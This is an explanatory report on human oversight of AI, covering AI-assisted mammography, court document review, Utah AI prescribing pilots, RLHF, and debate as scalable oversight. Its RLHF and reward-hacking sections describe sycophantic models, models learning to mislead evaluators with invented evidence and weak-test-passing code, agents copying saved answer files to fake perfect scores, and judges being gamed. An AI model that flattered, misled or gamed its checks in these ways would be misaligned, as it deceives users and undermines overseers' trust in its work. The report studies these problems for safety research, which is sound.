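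The AI-supported group needed 44.2% fewer readings because only 7.2% of its scans received the top score. The two groups had almost the same number of false alarms, 772 against 765.

The trial shows that this arrangement is at least not much worse than double reading, but it doesn't show that it prevents interval cancers. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the confidence interval rules out a larger one. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

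The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation because AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues' findings are somewhat reassuring, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI-supported group had no increase in the low-grade growths least likely to become dangerous.

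In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, the AI's score appeared to track risk well. In the AI-supported group, the 7% of scans with a score of 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found. One in 14 of those scans led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 212 for scores of 8 and 9, and about one in 5,000 for scores of 1 to 7. These figures may exaggerate the score's accuracy, because the radiologists could see the score and may have looked harder at scans with high scores.

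### What the trial does not isolate

MASAI reduced the number of readers for most scans, showed the readers a risk score and marked suspicious areas, while the control group had none of these changes. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from routing and how much from the scores or marks. To separate these effects, researchers would need two more groups, one in which AI chose the number of readers but the radiologists saw no scores or marks, and one in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's help.

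Lång and colleagues deliberately showed the radiologists the scores, hoping to turn the bias that AI introduces into an advantage. Radiologists who know that cancer is very rare among low-scoring scans should raise fewer false alarms on them, and should miss fewer cancers when they know a scan is high-risk. The false alarm rate suggests that the radiologists did not simply follow the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans were in the highest-risk category, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. But Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely on the system more as they come to trust it.

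The trial also didn't test what happens when nobody reads a scan, because at least one radiologist read every scan in both groups. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues that analysed 30,724 past examinations. The study estimated that sending only the scans with high AI scores to radiologists could cut their reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The estimate is promising, but a study of old scans can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the suspicious ones.

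Other studies suggest that results depend heavily on how a clinic uses AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found that using AI to sort scans reduced recalls by 11% on average. When AI was used as an independent reader, the effect ranged from a 20% fall in recalls to a 90% rise, depending partly on how the clinic settled disagreements between the AI and the radiologist. Most of the sorting studies found cancer at about the same rate as double reading, and MASAI was the clear outlier with a higher rate. Other screening programmes can therefore be more confident of saving work than of detecting more cancers.

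The trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, lists a randomised trial in a second health system as a priority. In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI in breast screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

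### Checking default judgments

In some organisations, the law or the stakes require a person to decide every case. AI can still help if checking its work is quicker than doing the work from scratch. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debt collection cases in Los Angeles. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, and the court has to check that the company's paperwork meets the legal requirements.

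The court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented it, such as a debt too old to enforce. In another 10%, the company had asked for too much money, and 32% had errors that it should have corrected first. The researchers also sampled 92 requests without regard to outcome. The court, reviewing without AI, had rejected none of them, although six had defects serious enough to block judgment.

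The researchers then built an assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. For each legal requirement, it searches the case file, extracts the relevant quotes and tables, and confirms that they appear in the file. After this check, it recommends a finding on whether the case meets the requirement and links to the cited pages.

In a test of the assistant, 66 law students were randomly assigned to review cases with or without it. All the students had 80 minutes of training, used the same checklist and had up to ten minutes per case. The comparison covered 204 case reviews in each group. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time.

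Averaging the published results for the seven requirements gives about 88% accuracy for the students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together. The gain over the assistant alone is small, and the study doesn't show that it is statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the two do better together than either does alone. People who have the final say over a more accurate system often make its results less accurate, but the students didn't.

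Students using the assistant caught more defects and also made more correct approvals, so it didn't just make them approve or reject more often. They caught 94% of defects that should have reduced the amount of the judgment, compared with 61% without the assistant, though only 18 of the reviewed cases had such defects. For defects that should have blocked judgment, the catch rate rose from 73% to 82%, based on just 11 cases. Correct approvals rose from 82% to 91%. Assisted students accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

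The students saw the AI's verdicts and benefited from them, which may seem to conflict with the DeepMind study. The main difference is probably how often the verdicts were right. The assistant was right in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, so the students saw fewer wrong verdicts that could mislead them. In the DeepMind study, the AI was right on only 60.5% of the sentences given to raters. The students could also check a cited payment date in seconds, while a quote from a website may not settle whether a broad claim is true. Neither explanation has been tested directly, because no group in the court study saw the evidence without the recommendation.

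The students' results may not hold for court staff, who have more experience but also more cases. The students had more than twice as much time per case as the court's attorneys, and their checklist may have improved accuracy by itself. They also used the assistant too briefly to show whether attention fades over months. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court to examine these effects.

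### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing a different way to reduce human review, in which oversight loosens as the number of treated patients grows. In October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how the physician's role changes:

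| Patients | What the physician does |
| --- | --- |
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions after the fact |
| After the 500th | Checks a sample each week |

Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the physician's role changes from human-in-the-loop to human-over-the-loop. The agreement lasts 12 months from the day the service opens to customers. The state relaxes certain rules for the company but does not endorse its technology.

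Evidence that the next stage is safe has to come from how the 100 patients' prescriptions turned out, not just from the fact that 100 patients were treated. Each step removes a different protection.

After the first 100 patients, a wrong prescription can reach someone before a physician has seen it. To justify reviewing prescriptions later, the pilot would have to show that harmful errors are rare and that physicians can correct those that occur in time. A high approval rate wouldn't be enough, because physicians might approve prescriptions without reading them closely. For some patients, physicians could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and an independent dermatologist could settle serious disagreements. Planting errors would measure how many mistakes the physicians catch. The delay before review also matters. A patient can quickly stop using a cream that irritates the skin,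 but if the AI mistakes another condition for acne, a late review could delay the right treatment.

After the 500th patient, physicians may never see most of the prescriptions. Reducing review this far needs evidence about patients' health as well as physicians' opinions of the prescriptions. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so a popular service could reach its 500th patient before anyone knows how the first 100 responded. The pilot also needs results for different kinds of patients. Acne can look different on dark skin, and some common acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, but the first 500 patients may include few people with dark skin or few who are pregnant. Even if none of the 500 prescriptions contained a harmful error, that wouldn't rule out a harmful error rate of one in 200.

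An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, handles differences between drugs more carefully. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew prescriptions in that class by itself. Reviewers then sample about 10% of renewals at random. Counting each class separately prevents a good record with common drugs from justifying less review of drugs the AI has rarely handled.

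That pilot still met strong opposition from doctors. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the state in April 2026, urging it to suspend the programme. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Publishing the number and seriousness of errors at each stage would let outsiders judge whether the state had good reason to loosen review.

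Physicians should go back to approving every prescription if the company replaces the AI model, adds new drugs or finds more errors in the weekly sample, because the old system's record is weak evidence about the new one.

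## Can human ratings train a system that knows more than its raters?

The physicians in Utah check the output of a finished system. Human judgement also enters earlier, when developers train a system on people's ratings. The model may learn a rater's error and repeat it in outputs that no rater sees, whereas a reviewer who misses an error lets one bad output through.

### How training on human feedback works

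A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't by itself make it a useful assistant. Developers usually add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the choices by giving each answer a score, called its reward.
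3. Developers train the first model to write answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. Conversely, if raters choose A 80% of the time, the gap between the rewards must be ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding ten points to every reward would not change it.

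For the third step, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards, and the new probabilities are scaled to add up to 100%. Real training only approximates this result.

### Random errors and systematic errors

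Suppose attentive raters prefer the correct answer to a wrong one 90% of the time, but click the wrong button at random in 20% of comparisons. The correct answer still wins 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The gap in rewards shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05, but it still favours the correct answer, and collecting more ratings lets the reward model estimate it more accurately. Systematic errors don't average out this way, because if most raters make the same mistake, collecting more ratings only reinforces the mistake in the reward model.

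Suppose that the benefits office trains a chatbot to answer questions about a complicated rule. Before training, 60% of its answers are correct but cautious, 30% are confident but wrong, and 10% are nonsense. The raters can't check the rule and are impressed by confidence, so they prefer the confident wrong answer to the cautious correct one 60% of the time. They do recognise nonsense, and prefer the correct answer to it 90% of the time. If the correct answer has a reward of 0, the confident wrong answer gets 0.41 and the nonsense gets −2.20. The formula then gives these results:

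| Strength of training (β) | Correct but cautious | Confident but wrong | Nonsense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (before training) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| 2 | 47% | 53% | under 1% |
| 5 | 21% | 79% | under 1% |
| 10 | 3% | 97% | under 1% |

The average reward rises with every row, while the share of correct answers falls from 60% to 3%. The developers might not notice, because the nonsense disappears first and the chatbot looks better.

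Suppose instead that the raters prefer the correct answer to the confident wrong one 60% of the time. At a training strength of 5, 94% of the chatbot's answers would be correct. Raters can therefore train a model that is right far more often than they are. Training amplifies the raters' preference whether it favours correct or wrong answers, so the direction of that preference matters more than its strength.

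The formula only changes how often the model gives each answer, so the model must already produce the correct answer some of the time. Shapira and colleagues also show that the shift is small when the model gave the same kind of answer nearly every time before training.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped labels in a public set of human preferences to measure how errors affect real reward models. Randomly swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between preferred and rejected answers for a small reward model, while a larger one needed 33%. Swapping the 30% of labels where one answer was clearly better left the signal largely intact, but swapping the 30% where the two answers were closest nearly destroyed it. People presumably make most of their mistakes on such close calls.

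Wu also showed 50 raters answers they had rejected and asked why they had chosen them. The raters failed to notice 91% of these substitutions, and some praised the answers they had rejected. This suggests that many ratings reflect weak preferences, but it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

### Do raters favour agreement?

The best-studied systematic error is a preference for answers that agree with the user. It can make a model sycophantic, meaning it endorses users' views when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

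Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons and found that, other things being equal, raters somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful answers. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception above a brief correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, although the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings were probably only part of the cause.

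In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. User approval also misled the company's launch decision. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it.

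More recently, Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models prompts in which the user held a false belief, along with 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. For about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers earned a higher average reward. Selecting the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the formula predicts. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

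Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how widespread the preference for agreeable answers is. They examined three sets of human ratings and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a set designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

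These results weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery, but even a modest preference can have large effects after training. In the set with the 10.6-point gap, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 59% of the comparisons where the answers differed in agreeableness. That is close to the 60% in the chatbot example, though in many of those cases the raters were right to prefer agreement.

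### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes a model's errors harder to spot. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long story was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. The evaluators didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

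| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and cited more convincing made-up evidence. Their faulty programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

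However, the story experiments had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its reward only by making its answers sound correct. With a newer model, the full story and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

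Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they corrected only one of the three experiments. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism still matters here because a system that knows more than its raters has access to the truth, while the model in the story experiments usually didn't. The programming result is somewhat stronger evidence, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too.

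*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, but on a marketplace task the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### How quickly does a model exploit its judge?

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, timed it by training small language models on school maths problems. The reward came from an AI judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters after 150 training steps:

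| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct | Steps until the judge was half fooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 21 |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 37 |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 90 |
| Answer key | no judge | 61% → 65% | no judge |

A judge was "half fooled" when its rate of accepting wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%. Each step used 64 answers, so the weakest judge reached this point after about 1,300 answers and the strongest after about 5,800. One solution that fooled the strongest judge was correct until the final addition, where it gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

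A better judge slowed and limited the exploitation but didn't make the model more accurate. Using the answer key instead raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points in a larger test (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). A smaller model made no clear gain even with the answer key, so a judge's errors aren't the only reason training can fail. Wang's models are tiny by current standards, and the study doesn't show how quickly a leading model would exploit a human rater.

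How quickly a model learns to exploit a judge also depends on whether it ever happens to produce the kind of answer the judge wrongly accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the judge was built to accept any answer that lacked the required box. One model began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. A rating scheme that worked well for an older model may therefore fail with a newer one that tries different kinds of answer.

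People can sometimes read how a model has learned to exploit its rewards. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave an AI system flawed rewards and let it improve another model's written instructions instead of changing the model itself. In one task, the model had to solve a word puzzle and list possible faults in its solution. It could earn a higher reward by leaving the faults out, because mentioning them made the AI judge more likely to notice them. The improved instructions often described such tricks openly, and deleting those passages reduced the reward hacking and raised the quality of the answers. Someone reading the instructions could therefore remove a trick once instead of catching it in every answer. But most of the experiments had asked the system to look for such tricks, so instructions written without that request might describe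 them less clearly.

### Rewards checked by a program

The most direct substitute for a rater is a program that checks the result, for example by comparing a number with an answer key or running tests on code. This avoids raters' tendency to favour confident prose. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their model for actual correctness, its accuracy improved and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

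A scoring program checks only what its programmers thought to check. Wen and colleagues rewarded code using a program that passed any solution that succeeded on the two simplest tests. They chose this reward to imitate their human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the model learned to pass simple tests with faulty code. Automated scoring can also be open to cheating. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), AI agents found saved result files, opened them and copied the expected answers. Runs in which this happened scored 100% on all six sets of tests, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

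Programmatic rewards still depend on human judgement about what to test and what counts as a pass. The benefits office could use a program to check whether an award was added up correctly, but someone must first decide which income counts. If people can state the requirement precisely enough, a machine-checked proof can cover every case, not just the tested ones.

### Ratings from another model

A second substitute is to have an AI model compare the answers using written principles. Anthropic researchers introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. According to Sharma and colleagues, Claude 2's reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

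When an AI judge applies written principles, people use their judgement to word the principles instead of rating individual answers, and that wording can cause systematic errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge turn values such as empathy and social harmony into marking criteria, then trained a small model on its ratings. Emphasising these values, rather than playing them down, raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to favour sycophancy. Randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

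People also have to decide whether the AI judge is any good, usually by comparing it with human raters. An October 2026 study described in *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this comparison can mislead. Human reviewers and four AI models scored 70 student research proposals from 1 to 5 and ranked those that addressed the same question. The table compares each judge with the average of the human panel. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

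| Judge | Average error in scores | Agreement on ranking (Kendall's tau) | Agreement on the best proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual human reviewer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.21 | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | 0.02 | 30% |

GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the panel's average than a typical reviewer's were, but its rankings agreed with the panel's less well than a typical reviewer's did. Qwen's scores were about as close to the average as a reviewer's, but its rankings had almost no relation to the panel's.

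A judge with a low average error can still fail to rank proposals that are similar in quality. If the panel gives three proposals 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8, a judge that gives all three 3.5 has an average error of only 0.2, but its scores don't show which is best. A judge that gives them 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8 has an average error of 1.0 but ranks them perfectly. The second judge would be much better for training, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, but a developer who chose by average error would pick the first.

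The human reviewers had an advantage because the panel average presumably included their own scores. Each question also had only three or four proposals, and most of the AI models were old by late 2026. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to proposals that students had written with AI help, but the human panel did not. That could be a systematic bias, but the difference between GPT-4.1 and the panel was not quite statistically significant, and the two groups of students had mostly worked on different questions.

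AI judges agree with people much more often when the criteria are clear. In Biddulph and Carroll's study, judges that had to say whether a response contained a specific trick matched human labels 88% of the time, while the two human labellers agreed with each other 93% of the time. High agreement on a small sample may not hold on a larger one. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

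### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A third approach, weak-to-strong training, is meant for cases where the supervisor knows less than the model. A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, and researchers hope it will learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes. They often use a small AI model as the supervisor, to stand in for people who will one day oversee more capable systems.

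Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied the closely related problem of which judge errors a model carries over to new questions. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Most of the judges were of similar size, so the study doesn't directly test a much weaker supervisor.

A judge's errors spread to new questions far more when they cover a whole category than when they have no pattern. When the errors had no pattern, the model memorised the wrong answers the judge rewarded, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. In contrast, one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. On questions it had never trained on, the model then refused to name 98% of the former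 capitals it had known. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right.

To confirm the cause, the researchers copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. With a judge that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the model refused 5% of former capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges shared the doubt. The problem also didn't show up in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate.

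The judges passed on far less of their knowledge than of their bias. Judges that knew the right answers corrected only about one extra answer in 100 on new questions. Sampling 32 answers from the untrained model and rewarding the most common one gave nearly the same results without a judge. These results support the idea that a supervisor can train a model that knows more than they do, because most of the knowledge is already in the model. They also show how a supervisor can suppress that knowledge by consistently rejecting one kind of right answer.

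Even the version without a judge relied on a human decision about scoring. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned nothing and "I don't know" earned half a point, so answering scored better on average than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. For a benefits chatbot, where a wrong answer could cost a family its rent, the office might want a much higher threshold. The model's own majority vote can't set that threshold or correct a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

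### Can approval define a good output?

Some qualities are almost defined by people's approval. If the benefits office wants its letters to seem polite to claimants, the claimants' reactions largely determine whether it has succeeded. It is also up to people to decide how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments.

Whether a particular claimant qualifies, however, depends only on the rule and the claimant's circumstances, so raters can approve a wrong answer. In such cases, their approval is only evidence that an output is good, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often they approve bad outputs.

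Training can make raters' approval weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers are right, and that raters approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. An approved answer is then right 67% of the time. Now suppose training makes wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them. Raters then approve more answers overall, but an approved answer is right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for all answers.

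A developer who counted every approved answer as good couldn't detect this change. Wen, Wang and their colleagues found it only because they had a separate standard of correctness. For factual work, developers need evidence that they haven't used as a reward, such as an answer key kept out of training or a slow check by experts. They should examine it separately for each kind of question, since an average can hide a category in which the raters are usually wrong. More ratings of the same kind won't fix such a category, but raters might do better with help, for example by watching AI models debate the answer.

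## Can AI help people judge work they could not check alone?

Debate between AI models is one form of scalable oversight, a group of methods meant to keep supervision accurate when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisors. These methods use AI to turn a question that people can't answer reliably into a smaller one that they can. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. A typical debate has four steps:

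1. Two models defend opposing answers to a question, such as whether a claimant qualifies for housing support.
2. Each model presents its case to a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model.
3. Each model points out errors in the other's case and answers criticism of its own, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge decides which answer is right. If developers are using the debate for training, the winner earns a reward.

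Debate should favour the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie. A model that defends a false answer has to keep its whole story consistent, while its opponent only needs to find one flaw that the judge can recognise.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge then decides, sometimes after asking it questions. In many experiments the researchers assign the answer, so the model argues for the wrong one half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human ratings, because nobody with the same knowledge contradicts the model.

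### Settling a million steps with 23 bits

Debate would be of little use if the judge had to follow all of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. For a computation of s steps, they proved that the judge needs to inspect at most this many bits (single values of 0 or 1):

log₂(s) + 3

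A step here is one logic operation on two inputs. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is. Engineers can build any computation of a fixed size from such operations.

The proof uses a technique called cross-examination, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose that people qualify for housing support if they have both a low income and a high rent, or if they have an exemption. A claimant has a low income (1), a high rent (1) and no exemption (0). The first step combines income and rent with AND, which gives 1. The second combines that result with the exemption using OR, which also gives 1, so the claimant qualifies.

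A debater called Alice falsely argues that the answer is 0. She has to write down a value for every step, and she can end with 0 in only two ways. If she writes 0 for the first step, her opponent Bob points to that step, because 1 AND 1 can't give 0. If she writes 1 for the first step and 0 for the second, Bob points to the second, because 1 OR 0 can't give 0.

The same reasoning works for any number of steps. If every value followed from its inputs, the final value would be right, so a wrong final value means that at least one step is wrong by itself. If Alice is honest, there is no such step for Bob to find. Either way, the judge only has to check the step that Bob chooses.

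For a computation with 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576, the judge reads:

- 20 bits to learn which step Bob is disputing, since 20 bits can distinguish 2²⁰ locations
- 1 bit for the value that Alice gave that step
- 2 bits for the step's inputs

The judge therefore reads 23 bits in total, while reading all of Alice's values would mean reading more than a million. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit, so a computation of about a trillion steps (2⁴⁰) requires 43. These totals are close to the minimum, because a judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits whenever the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input.

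The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The judge is right about the disputed step.
- Everyone agrees in advance on the exact computation. The housing rule above is precise enough, but a question such as whether a claimant behaved reasonably is not.
- The debaters have unlimited computing power, so Alice can carry out the whole computation and Bob can find any mistake in it.
- Bob wants to win. If he misses the mistake or helps Alice to hide it, the judge never sees it.

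The assumption about the judge is the most important one for human oversight. In the proof, the judge only has to look up one logic operation, but a person might have to decide whether a gift from a relative counts as income. As in training on human ratings, systematic mistakes are the main danger. If judges consistently misjudge one kind of step, a dishonest debater can try to make its false answer depend on such a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how debate should handle questions about human values, and whether debates between real language models would need so few checks.

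### When Bob can't find the mistake

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest model could produce an argument with so many parts that an equally capable opponent can't find the flaw in a reasonable time, even if it can identify the conclusion as false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and three co-authors proposed a new protocol to address it in October 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol as a debate in which one debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims. The other debater, Bob, then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in those claims or picks one of them for the debate to continue on.

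Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim fails this test, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check her count without reading all 66. If he picks one at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of picking one she is wrong about, and if he checks ten, he will find at least one such paper about 95% of the time.

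Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single error would overturn her majority, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Under the new rules, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable for questions that rely on fuzzy human judgement, because nobody should trust a conclusion that one small error could reverse.

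Alice can then split her claim about the paper Bob picked into smaller claims, and Bob can pick one of those, until a person can answer the remaining question. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each of three levels, he catches a lie in at least one debate out of 64 on average. About 290 repetitions would catch it 99% of the time. Splitting each claim into 99 parts at all three levels would produce nearly a million claims to check.

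In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other debater does, and this guarantee holds for every question. An earlier protocol for the same class of problems gave a guarantee only on average across questions. But the new protocol saves little work on a long chain of reasoning in which every step has to be right, because no kind of argument is more sensitive to errors.

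The protocol also treats the person's answer to the last question as correct by definition. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol using human judgement this way can need substantially less work from the debaters. Theoretical work has therefore nearly minimised how much of an argument anyone has to check, but it hasn't made people's answers more accurate.

### What happened when people judged debates

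Experiments with people are needed to show whether they can judge well with AI help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people recruited online. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. Participants in the debate groups then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Those in the consultancy group questioned one copy that argued for an assigned statement.

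| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in all three debate results are statistically significant, but the small drop with consultancy is not. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Guessing between two statements would be right 50% of the time, so the single judges started below chance and ended 7.6 points above it.

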